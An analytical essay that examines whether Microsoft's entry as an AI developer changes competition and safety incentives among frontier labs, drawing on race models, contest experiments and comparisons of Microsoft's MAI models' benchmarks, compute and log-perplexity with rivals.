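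In all of these calculations, a firm can't build up a lead. Its chance of success next month is the same whether it has been working for a week or a decade. That is clearly wrong for AI, where developers reuse data, code and experience. Gilbert's *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* reviews models that correct this. If enough accumulated research guarantees success, a leader far enough ahead can proceed as if the others did not exist. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that only has to stop the others from passing. More entrants well behind the leader shouldn't change its pace.

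That result weakens when the models allow for luck, because a follower may skip ahead. A leader may also reduce its effort and rely on what it already knows while the follower works harder to catch up, as in simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski that Gilbert describes. Which prediction is more accurate depends on how often AI developers overtake one another. If the order changes every few months, a well-funded follower is a credible competitor.

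### Price pressure and the inverted U

Microsoft may affect its rivals first through prices, since it markets several of its models mainly as cheap. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied how price competition relates to invention, using data on 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured invention by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin, so an industry whose prices barely cover costs scores close to 1.

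Innovation rose with competition and then fell, forming an inverted U. It peaked at a competition level of about 0.95, which corresponds to a margin of 5 percent. Because innovation can itself affect margins, Aghion and colleagues also used changes caused by government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve.

Their explanation assumes two firms in each industry. If the firms are level, tougher competition lowers their current profits and makes pulling ahead more valuable, so both innovate more. If one is behind, tougher competition lowers the reward for catching up, so the laggard innovates less. Where competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries are level and more competition increases innovation. Where competition is fierce, level firms quickly pull apart and laggards are slow to catch up, so most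 industries have a leader and a laggard, and more competition mostly discourages innovation.

The leading AI labs are probably close enough to each other for the first effect to apply, which supports the added-racer argument that a low-priced follower can speed up the leaders. The same price pressure makes catching up less rewarding for smaller followers and for Microsoft, though Microsoft can spread the cost of a model over Windows, Office and its cloud business.

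But the curve describes profit margins, not the number of firms. The model always has two firms, so adding Microsoft has no direct counterpart in it, and a new entrant that matched everyone's prices would hardly move the industry along the curve. Frontier AI is also hard to place on the curve. A developer that spends more on training than it earns has a negative margin, so it scores above 1 on a measure that treats 1 as perfect competition.

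Later evidence is mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, judged that the inverted U had held up reasonably well, and that competition is more often associated with more innovation than with less. Both have an interest in the question, as Griffith worked on the original study. They also cite work by Aamir Hashmi that found a negative relationship in American data, possibly because firms in American industries were less evenly matched. A study of Spanish firms found a positive relationship. This literature makes it plausible that a cheap follower speeds up evenly matched leaders, but it can't show that Microsoft does.

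### When many teams can cut corners

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies safety with a different method, evolutionary game theory, in which teams copy whichever strategies earn the most. Development takes many rounds, and each round brings in some income. A safe team pays for precautions. A careless team skips them and works k times as fast, but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

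Their best-known result concerns a short race in which the final prize, averaged over the rounds, is far larger than the income from any round. Two teams face a dilemma if the probability of a setback is between 1 − 1/k and 1 − 1/(3k), where k is how many times as fast a careless team is as a safe one. Within that range, all teams would be better off if everyone were safe, but they all become careless because they copy whatever succeeds. If k is 1.5, the range is 33 to 78 percent. Above the range, the risk is high enough that teams choose to be safe without outside pressure.

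For N teams, the lower limit stays the same and the upper limit becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × k), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Extra teams widen the range in which the dilemma occurs because a bigger group is more likely to include at least one careless team, which then wins. By this formula, with the same speed advantage, the upper limit is 94.2 percent for five teams and only rises to 95.5 percent with a sixth. Most of the widening happens between two teams and five, and frontier AI had several serious developers before Microsoft joined.

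"Better off" here refers only to the developers' own average earnings, so when a setback is unlikely, carelessness counts as the better outcome in the model even if outsiders would suffer. Han and colleagues found that the dilemma also widens with more teams in a long race, where income along the way matters more than the prize, but there the teams are often more careful than is good for their earnings. Citing the many-team result as a warning about Microsoft therefore assumes a short race with a very large prize.

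The model also assumes that every team interacts with every other on equal terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) relaxed this assumption and found much less careless behaviour when a few teams had many connections and most had few. Microsoft looks like one of the well-connected teams, because it supplies, funds and competes with other developers. But the simulations had populations of 100 or more, so it is doubtful that the results apply to half a dozen laboratories.

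A team's strategy in these models doesn't depend on whether it is winning. But Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that people who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave similarly, one that falls behind may act less safely even when the leader ignores it.

### What a 27 percent stake does to rivalry

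Ordinary race models assume that competitors own no stake in each other, but Microsoft held 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025. If Microsoft takes a dollar of profit from OpenAI, its share of OpenAI's profit falls by 27 cents, so its net gain is about 73 cents. If new investors have since reduced the stake to, say, 20 percent, the net gain is 80 cents.

That sum assumes that every dollar OpenAI loses goes to Microsoft, but in a price war OpenAI can lose more than Microsoft gains. Suppose Microsoft cuts its prices and earns an extra dollar, while OpenAI cuts its own to keep its customers and loses four. With a 27 percent stake, Microsoft bears $1.08 of that loss and ends up 8 cents worse off. It breaks even when OpenAI loses about $3.70 for each dollar Microsoft gains. So the stake discourages price wars much more than it discourages winning customers one at a time.

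In the disaster model, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also lowers its enmity. If Microsoft cares only about profit and gets 27 percent of the value of an OpenAI victory, its enmity towards OpenAI, e, is 0.73 instead of 1. Suppose OpenAI leads Microsoft by 0.1 and nobody else is close. OpenAI can then set its safety at 0.1/0.73, or about 0.14, and the risk of disaster falls from 90 to 86 percent. If Microsoft leads and OpenAI is second, the effect disappears, because the runner-up's enmity limits how safe the leader can be, and OpenAI has no comparable stake in Microsoft.

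Economists would also expect Microsoft to be less keen to invent because of its stake in OpenAI. Gilbert describes the "replacement effect", in which a firm that already earns money from an old product gains less from a new one that displaces it. Some of Microsoft's existing income comes through OpenAI.

The 73-cent figure leaves out Microsoft's income from OpenAI's revenue share and cloud spending, so Microsoft may lose considerably more than 27 cents for each dollar it takes from OpenAI. Other omissions make competing more attractive. Microsoft can't spend its portion of OpenAI's profit as it likes, and the calculation puts no value on independence. The figure also applies only to OpenAI, since a dollar taken from Google is worth the full dollar. The stake probably makes Microsoft compete less aggressively with OpenAI, but OpenAI has no matching reason to hold back against Microsoft.

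### How well the assumptions fit Microsoft

Both safety models produce their worst results when a single prize outweighs everything earned on the way to it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a race needs a definite end state, and point out that countries don't race to increase GDP. They are writing mainly about governments, for which the prize would be an advantage large enough to dominate everyone else. They doubt that the first to build AGI would necessarily gain such an advantage.

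The disaster model, which assumes a single prize, fits companies even less well, at least today. Several developers sell frontier models at the same time, customers use more than one, and a new release may lead for only a few weeks. Microsoft can make money by selling cheaper models without ever taking the lead. If superintelligence turns out to be a single prize, as some of its builders expect, the disaster model becomes more relevant. But that model also implies that a team known to be in third place or lower has no influence on the leader's precautions. If there are many smaller prizes, a follower has more effect on prices and the pace of releases, but losing one prize is much less likely to lead to catastrophe. It is therefore inconsistent to combine the danger from the single-prize model with the importance of followers from models with many prizes.

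In these models, a new team also takes nothing from the existing ones. That can fit the buying baseline but not the funding baseline. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 with Microsoft's backing and the runner-up has 0.7. With enmity at 1, the risk is 80 percent. If Microsoft withdraws its support and the leader drops to 0.8, the gap halves to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent, even if Microsoft's own team reaches only 0.5. If Microsoft instead hires people away from the runner-up and lowers its capability to 0.65, the gap widens to 0.25 and the risk falls to 75 percent. A weak entrant can therefore change the winner's behaviour, and so raise or lower the risk, depending on which team it takes resources from.

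Microsoft's entry added less than a full team to the number of independent developers, if the count starts before its 2024 deal with Inflection, another model developer. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in that deal, which came close to a merger. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers as the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

In the disaster model, teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. None of these cases fits Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft's licence gives it a view of OpenAI's research, while OpenAI sees little more of Microsoft's work than the public does. This access could make Microsoft better than other followers at judging whether an attempt to overtake is worth the risk.

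The assumption that safety trades off against speed fits best, but only in part. Testing a model before release takes time, but subtracting safety from capability point for point rules out the possibility that some precautions help a developer sell its product. A company that wants to put agents into other businesses' spreadsheets and code needs them to stay within their instructions, so some safety work pays for itself. To the extent that Microsoft's customers demand this, its rivals have less to gain from skipping that work.

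The formal models are least realistic about the losers. In the disaster race, a team that doesn't win causes neither harm nor benefit, however careless or careful it is. Real developers release AI models even when they are behind, and Microsoft can put one in front of an enormous number of Windows and Office users. Its own precautions would therefore matter even if no rival changed a release date because of it.

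## What experiments and contest data show about adding a rival

Formal models assume that teams work out their best move, but real people often don't. Researchers have therefore run experimental races in laboratories and online, and have studied programming contests in which the number of rivals varied almost by chance. Most of this work is not about AI, and the experiment closest to the subject did not vary the number of racers.

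### A race with a choice about safety

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more in that round, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent was safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent was unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

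Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, meaning that they put them on record before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and expected each person's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction held up, and the 60 and 90 percent groups behaved almost identically. The 10 percent group, which they added later, chose unsafe development more often than the others, by about a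 third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the test statistics and regressions agree on it.)

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, using a regression that estimates how each circumstance changes the odds of an unsafe choice. These are the results from their fullest version:

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Odds of an unsafe choice | p-value |
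|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent was unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | × 1.83 | 0.002 |
| Each step the participant was ahead | −0.296 | × 0.74 | 0.048 |
| Participant was unsafe in round 1 | 0.217 | × 1.24 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Participant was unsafe in the previous round | −0.193 | × 0.82 | above 0.1 |

If someone has a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development, an unsafe move by the opponent would raise it to about 65 percent. Falling one step further behind would instead raise it to about 57 percent.

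The result about falling behind gave the paper its title, but it is fragile. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only if both players chose the safe option in the previous round. If the participant had just chosen the unsafe option and the opponent the safe one, the coefficients add up to about +0.17, so people who were ahead took slightly more risk. The effect also loses statistical significance when the regression leaves out first-round choices. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of analysis that gives each pair its own baseline. In that analysis, the coefficient for the opponent's last move falls to 0.282, and neither it nor race position is significant at the 5 percent level.

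Exploratory results like these carry less weight because researchers choose what to test after seeing the data. A p-value of 0.048 means that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about one time in twenty, but that assumes a single test chosen in advance. Someone who tries several will often find one that passes by luck. The p-value for the opponent's last move is further below the usual 0.05 cutoff. Neither finding establishes a cause, though, because unsafe moves put players ahead, so a player's position partly reflects their earlier risk-taking. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, refitted the regression to the same data and got nearly the same coefficients, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show that other people would behave the same way.

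Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show what happens when a third joins. Nobody raced alone either, so it can't show how much risk people take without a rival. Recklessness also carried unusually little penalty for a player who was behind, because losers never suffered a setback. A real company that sells an unsafe product can be sued whatever its rank, so the game probably exaggerates how tempting risk is for a company that is behind.

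### More rivals, less effort, and sometimes a better winner

The best evidence on how the number of rivals affects a contest comes from TopCoder, a company that runs online programming contests. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and TopCoder divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20 people who competed directly with one another. Room sizes varied because the number of entrants wasn't always a multiple of 20 and some entrants never showed up. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses this variation to compare rooms that worked on the same problem, adjusting for contestants' skill. Its 9,661 observations each cover one problem in one room.

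Each additional rival lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, or 1.6 percent. Boudreau and colleagues attribute this to weaker incentives, since each person has a smaller chance of winning. But the best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. With more people competing, at least one attempt is more likely to be exceptional, even if everyone tries a little less.

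The type of problem determined which effect was larger. About half the problems belonged to a single field with a standard method, and on those each extra rival lowered the best score by about 5.5 points. On others that combined several fields, an extra rival raised the best score by about 2 points. One of these asked for the chance of scoring in a three-a-side basketball game, which required both geometry and graph theory.

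Frontier AI research is probably closer to the basketball problem, because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. This suggests that Microsoft's program could advance the frontier even if it made every laboratory slightly less motivated. But the program would add little if it repeated methods that OpenAI and Google have already tried.

Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so these numbers are hard to apply to a handful of AI developers. If each attempt gets a random score between 0 and 1, a sixth attempt raises the expected best score from 0.833 to 0.857, while an eighteenth raises it only from 0.944 to 0.947. The loss of motivation should also be larger in a small field, because an equal competitor's chance of winning falls from 20 to 16.7 percent when a sixth joins, but only from 5.9 to 5.6 percent when an eighteenth does. The contest data don't show which effect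 would be larger with so few competitors.

### Who tries harder

An average effect also doesn't show which competitors respond to an added rival. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (2015), Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti examined 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes, involving 2,775 contestants whom TopCoder had assigned to rooms at random. They estimated how people at each skill level performed with 19 competitors instead of 17.

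The weakest contestants hardly reacted to added rivals. Those in the middle did worse, and only the very best did better. Over 95 percent of the observations fell below the skill level at which the response turned positive.

Their explanation is that weak contestants had almost no chance of winning, so another rival changed little for them. Contestants in the middle already had many close competitors, and one more made extra effort less worthwhile. The best could usually win without their full effort, so they had room to try harder and did so to stay ahead. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, which corrects an earlier theory that everyone tries less hard when rivals are added, adds that with more contestants, the best one should expect to have to beat a higher score.

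If the leading AI laboratories respond like the best programmers, Microsoft's entry will make them work harder and discourage the developers just below them. But it is hard to decide which laboratories count as the best. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all exceptional among AI companies, but compared with one another they may be more like contestants in the crowded middle, where an extra rival reduced performance.

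### Patent races in the laboratory

TopCoder contestants all start a problem at the same time, but AI developers build on years of earlier work. Laboratory experiments that simulate patent races can include such head starts.

Isaac and Reynolds (1988), in *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model*, varied the number of participants and found that larger groups did more research in total. This result agrees with the standard theory of patent races and is the most direct experimental support for the idea that another developer increases total effort.

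In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) studied what happens when one competitor starts behind. They ran 470 two-player races with 94 participants in Montreal. The first player to accumulate 16 points of knowledge won a prize of 20 units. In each round, a player could buy 1 point for 0.2 units, 2 points for 0.8 units, or nothing. If both players invested, each also gained a point from the other's research.

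Players invested most when they were level. In the longer races, they bought an average of 1.65 points per round when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind, and the shorter races had the same order. Players who started ahead by 2 or 4 points won about 95 percent of the time, so leaders with a clear lead could invest slightly less. Kassab and Xie also review a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues, in which tougher competition made level firms invest more and firms that were behind invest less. But they also cite a 2002 experiment by Zizzo in which leaders invested no more than followers.

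In Kassab and Xie's game, players gained from a rival's research only in rounds when they did some of their own. Microsoft's position is similar, since it doesn't learn to train frontier models just by holding its licence. It may therefore give up less readily than the followers in the laboratory did.

### Does a larger field take more risk?

*The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared contests with two players and contests with eight. In some, a better performance only improved a player's odds of winning. In others, the best performer always won. Players were especially prone to take more risk when there were eight of them and the best performer always won. The number of competitors therefore seems to matter more when a tiny advantage decides everything, which isn't how the AI market works today. Going from two players to eight is also a much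 bigger change than adding one developer to an established field.

Pham and colleagues extended the safe-or-unsafe race to three, four and five players, but the players were AI models. Two small OpenAI models made these shares of unsafe choices:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

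There was no steady trend as players were added, and the choice of model mattered far more than the number of players. Adding players also changed the payoffs. If everyone played safely, each player earned 0.33 units per round in a group of three but lost 0.2 in a group of five. Pham and colleagues therefore don't claim to have isolated the effect of group size.

Pham and colleagues' results on race position are also mixed. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 19.7 percent of the time when leading and 33.1 percent when last, which resembles the human result. When the prompt made the company's executive more willing to take risks, the model chose unsafe development more often when leading than when last. They think this may be because unsafe choices had put the more reckless players in the lead.

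The models also probably did not always understand the game. In a separate test, a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22.2 percent of the time. The experiment is very weak evidence of how companies would behave.

### How well programmers and volunteers stand in for companies

Random assignment gives these studies a large advantage over observations of real industries. Companies tend to enter markets that are already growing fast, so it is hard to tell whether a new competitor caused the growth or followed it. In a randomized contest, if average scores are lower in rooms with an extra programmer, the extra programmer is very probably the cause.

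The size of the effect may not carry over to AI companies. TopCoder's prizewinners received $110 on average, and the Montreal participants received about 29 Canadian dollars. The programmers also had job prospects at stake, because employers, including Microsoft, used TopCoder ratings to screen applicants. They are better stand-ins than laboratory volunteers for people trying to solve hard technical problems. But in 75 minutes they could change only how hard they concentrated, while a company can respond to a rival by raising money, cutting prices or hiring the rival's staff.

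As in the formal models, an extra contestant takes no resources from the others, so the contests fit the buying baseline much better than the funding baseline.

Another weakness of the safety experiments is that an unsafe choice could hurt only the players' own earnings. Executives have to think about customers, regulators and sometimes their own consciences, but they can also leave other people to bear part of the damage. The first difference encourages caution and the second encourages risk, so the experiments may overstate or understate how much risk a company would take.

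### What this suggests about a company that starts behind

Microsoft might take more risk because it is behind, but the experimental evidence for this is modest. Microsoft also has less reason to gamble than the players in the safety race experiment, who got none of the prize if they lost, because it would still have its OpenAI licence and stake. This may apply less to the division that builds the models, since OpenAI's success wouldn't meet Suleyman's 2027 target.

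The better-supported finding is that people copy an opponent's unsafe move, so if Microsoft cut its testing short and gained customers as a result, its rivals might follow. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, where each player had only one competitor. OpenAI already watches Anthropic and Google, and Microsoft's conduct would be only one more reason for it to hurry or to be careful.

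It is less certain whether Microsoft affects the leaders at all. The best TopCoder contestants worked harder when almost anyone joined the room, while leaders in the Montreal races invested less than players who were level with their rivals. These results are compatible, because a strong programmer starts each problem without a lead and can't be sure of winning, whereas a Montreal leader could see the other player's score and knew how safe the lead was. AI developers are somewhere in between, because they can test one another's released models but can't see what is still in training. A follower a few months behind could therefore worry them more than its published results justify.

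## How Microsoft's models measure against the leading ones

Microsoft ran most of the tests of its models itself and chose which rivals to compare them with. A fair number of its results are unflattering, and those deserve more trust. Some of its tests compare finished models on tasks that users care about, while others compare base models on how well they predict text. Microsoft looks much closer to the frontier in the base-model comparisons.

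### The first two general-purpose models

Microsoft's earliest model, MAI-1-preview, entered LMArena's text ranking in 13th place in August 2025, CNBC reported, below models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. LMArena is a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. Rivals had little reason to plan around a model in 13th place, though it was a first attempt, made with a small number of chips.

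MAI-Thinking-1 followed in June 2026. Its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), compares it with models from Anthropic (Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6), OpenAI (GPT-5.4) and several Chinese developers. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The SWE-bench tests ask a model to fix real software, and Terminal-Bench asks it to complete tasks by typing commands. The scores are percentages:

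| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Best Chinese model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – | 93.1 (DeepSeek V3.2) |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 (Kimi K2.6) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 (DeepSeek V4) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 (Kimi K2.6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 69.0 (GLM-5.1) |

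Microsoft averaged its own scores over four runs and took the other models' scores from their developers' documents. The set-ups differ, so a gap of a point or two means little. The 29-point gap to GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench means a lot more, because that test is the closest of the five to the work companies now want agents to do. Microsoft attributes the gap to training the model with only two simple tools and no practice environments resembling the test. That is plausible, but it also means Microsoft hadn't yet done work its rivals had.

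The comparison with the Chinese models is the hardest to reconcile with the view that Microsoft adds another racer. Developers can download these models' weights, and at least one of them beat MAI-Thinking-1 on four of the five tests. Microsoft AI concedes that its model "does not lead the field". It was competitive for its size, an achievement for a new laboratory, but it offered no capability that wasn't already available.

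Microsoft itself also ran Sonnet 4.6 on 14 other tests of knowledge, safety, health and instruction following. MAI-Thinking-1 scored higher on four, tied on three and scored lower on seven. Its largest lead was on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, where it scored 69 to Sonnet's 50.

Suleyman also used human ratings to promote MAI-Thinking-1. Raters from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, compared pairs of answers to 1,276 English prompts, some written by experts and some taken from Copilot's logs. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6 in 49 percent of comparisons and Sonnet in 45 percent, with the rest tied. Against Opus 4.6, Microsoft's model won 43 percent and lost 52 percent. The preference over Sonnet mostly reflects how the model writes, since raters liked its style and found it more concise but saw no clear difference in accuracy, completeness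 or following instructions. They also didn't test it as an agent, because Microsoft had removed prompts that needed outside tools.

### How much compute the base models took

MAI-Base-1 is the base model under MAI-Thinking-1. (Suleyman sometimes calls the two base models MAI-1 Base and MAI-2 Base.) The compute figures below use the rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

| | MAI-Base-1 | MAI-Base-2 |
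|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 35 billion | 80 billion |
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Pretraining tokens | 30 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Nvidia GB200 chips | 8,192 | 16,000 |
| Length of run | about 21 days | 38 days |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Microsoft then trained MAI-Base-1 on another 3.55 trillion tokens weighted towards science, mathematics and code, which brings its total to about 7 × 10²⁴.

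These numbers are consistent with the speed of the hardware. Microsoft gives the peak speed of a GB200 as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Lockwood, whose engineering notes reconstruct the MAI-Base-1 run from the technical report, infers that it lasted 510 hours. In that time, 8,192 chips at peak speed would have performed 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so Microsoft got about 17 percent of the maximum out of them. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports the chips and run length for MAI-Base-2, and the same calculation gives 18 percent. Microsoft got roughly the same amount of work from each chip in both runs, so any large gain in efficiency has to come from the model learning more per operation.

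Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so the comparison relies on estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Several developers have since had clusters of at least 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months at 40 percent of peak speed. If Suleyman was right that MAI-Base-2 needed a quarter of the compute used for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, OpenAI used about 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for that base model.

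MAI-Base-2 therefore used about as much training compute as GPT-4, and perhaps a tenth of what the largest clusters could provide. Microsoft is well behind the frontier in compute, but the model is clearly better than GPT-4's base model, so compute is a poor measure of where it stands.

### Log-perplexity and the figure of 0.819

A base model can't take most of the tests above, because it hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. Developers instead measure how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score 0. If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the three values are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 1.07.

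OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's log-perplexity scores on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), as part of a proposal for common limits on development. He argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, and that log-perplexity is the best way to track it. Suleyman replied the same day with Microsoft's scores on OpenAI's test, which OpenAI had given him permission to publish. The table combines the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with Microsoft's scores and a value for GPT-4.5 from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column converts each score into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

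| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's newer models | below 0.8 | above 45% |
| OpenAI model behind its major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

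Small differences on this scale separate a chatbot from a system that solves open problems in mathematics. MAI-Base-2 has covered about 60 percent of the distance between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. The remaining gap is 0.059, the same as the improvement between Microsoft's two base models. Microsoft would need one more generational improvement of that size to reach a level that OpenAI has already passed.

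The two companies' scores are unusually comparable because their models use the same tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Microsoft's technical report says that tokenizers trained in-house did slightly better, but Microsoft kept OpenAI's because its existing tools worked with it. Other developers use different tokenizers, so their scores per token aren't comparable. thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also used a different, older tokenizer, and that OpenAI may not have corrected their scores for the change. The comparison between MAI-Base-2 and GPT-4 is therefore less certain than the comparison with OpenAI's recent models.

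### "Stronger" in October, "same ballpark" in November

Suleyman's October claim to staff rested on a confidential test. Microsoft compared its model with several of OpenAI's, including the one behind GPT-5.6, codenamed Spud, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), citing Business Insider. Few other companies could have run the test. It measured log-perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to each token, and most developers don't show these to customers. Microsoft could get them because its licence covers OpenAI's weights.

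In November, he said only that the two models were in the same ballpark on OpenAI's test, and the statement Faisal quotes doesn't repeat the claim about compute. He may have been more careful in public, particularly since he needed OpenAI's permission. But the test was also different. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI's test is a set of its own internal source code. OpenAI's models may have an advantage on code written in OpenAI's style. In October, Microsoft presumably used its own tests, which would favor its own model. The two statements are compatible if the models are about equal and each does better on its own company's tests.

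"About equal" is the safer reading, because Microsoft would probably have said so if it had beaten OpenAI on OpenAI's own test. Equal performance would still be impressive for a laboratory whose first model ranked 13th fourteen months earlier, although GPT-5.6 had been on sale since at least July and OpenAI had moved on to stronger base models by the time Microsoft matched it.

### What a base-model score leaves out

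Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that log-perplexity covers only pretraining. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a general capability index, oaoage reports.

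OpenAI's models vary even more. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have base scores of about 0.904 on OpenAI's scale, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has a much better base score, 0.876, but scores 137 on the index, while o3, another reasoning model, scores 149. By base score alone, MAI-Base-1 matches GPT-4.5 and is clearly ahead of o3.

On OpenAI's chart, thezvi notes, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little despite being almost three years apart. MAI-Base-1 therefore had a better score than GPT-5.2's base model. But OpenAI reported 92.4 percent on GPQA Diamond and 80.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, well above MAI-Thinking-1's scores six months later. Since Microsoft's finished model was weaker despite its stronger base, its main weakness in June was evidently in what it did after pretraining. A good score for MAI-Base-2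 can't show whether Microsoft has fixed this.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much AI progress the score misses, using reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among those with equally good base models, scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose 52 percent as fast over time as the best open models' scores did, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models are similar, which Ivanov doesn't assume, roughly half of recent progress has come from outside pretraining.

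The number is also slightly unreliable. OpenAI's test contains only a small amount of unseen text, all of it code. Kaplan argues that a developer can shift its score through choices about training and the format of the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that would predict ordinary text badly because it was trained never to use the letter Z. They worry about developers who want to look weak. Microsoft has the opposite incentive, and a model tuned towards code would look stronger on this test than it is in general.

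### The November models and their prices

The November models are smaller and specialised. These are Microsoft AI's own comparisons:

| Model | Compared with | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | about 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Haiku 5.5 | equal | 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | better, on one security test | under 2% per task |

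The size of Microsoft's discount depends on which rival it is compared with. If MAI Code 2 costs 40 percent as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and 5 percent as much as Opus 5.5, then Opus 5.5 costs eight times as much as Sol, and a customer who wanted to save money could already have switched to OpenAI. Microsoft's contribution is the further 60 percent cut from Sol's price, which is still large.

It also may not last, because new models were already starting to replace the ones Microsoft had chosen for comparison. By 18 November, a day after Microsoft's launch, OpenAI had listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on a marketplace for AI models, according to a headline on overfeed.news.

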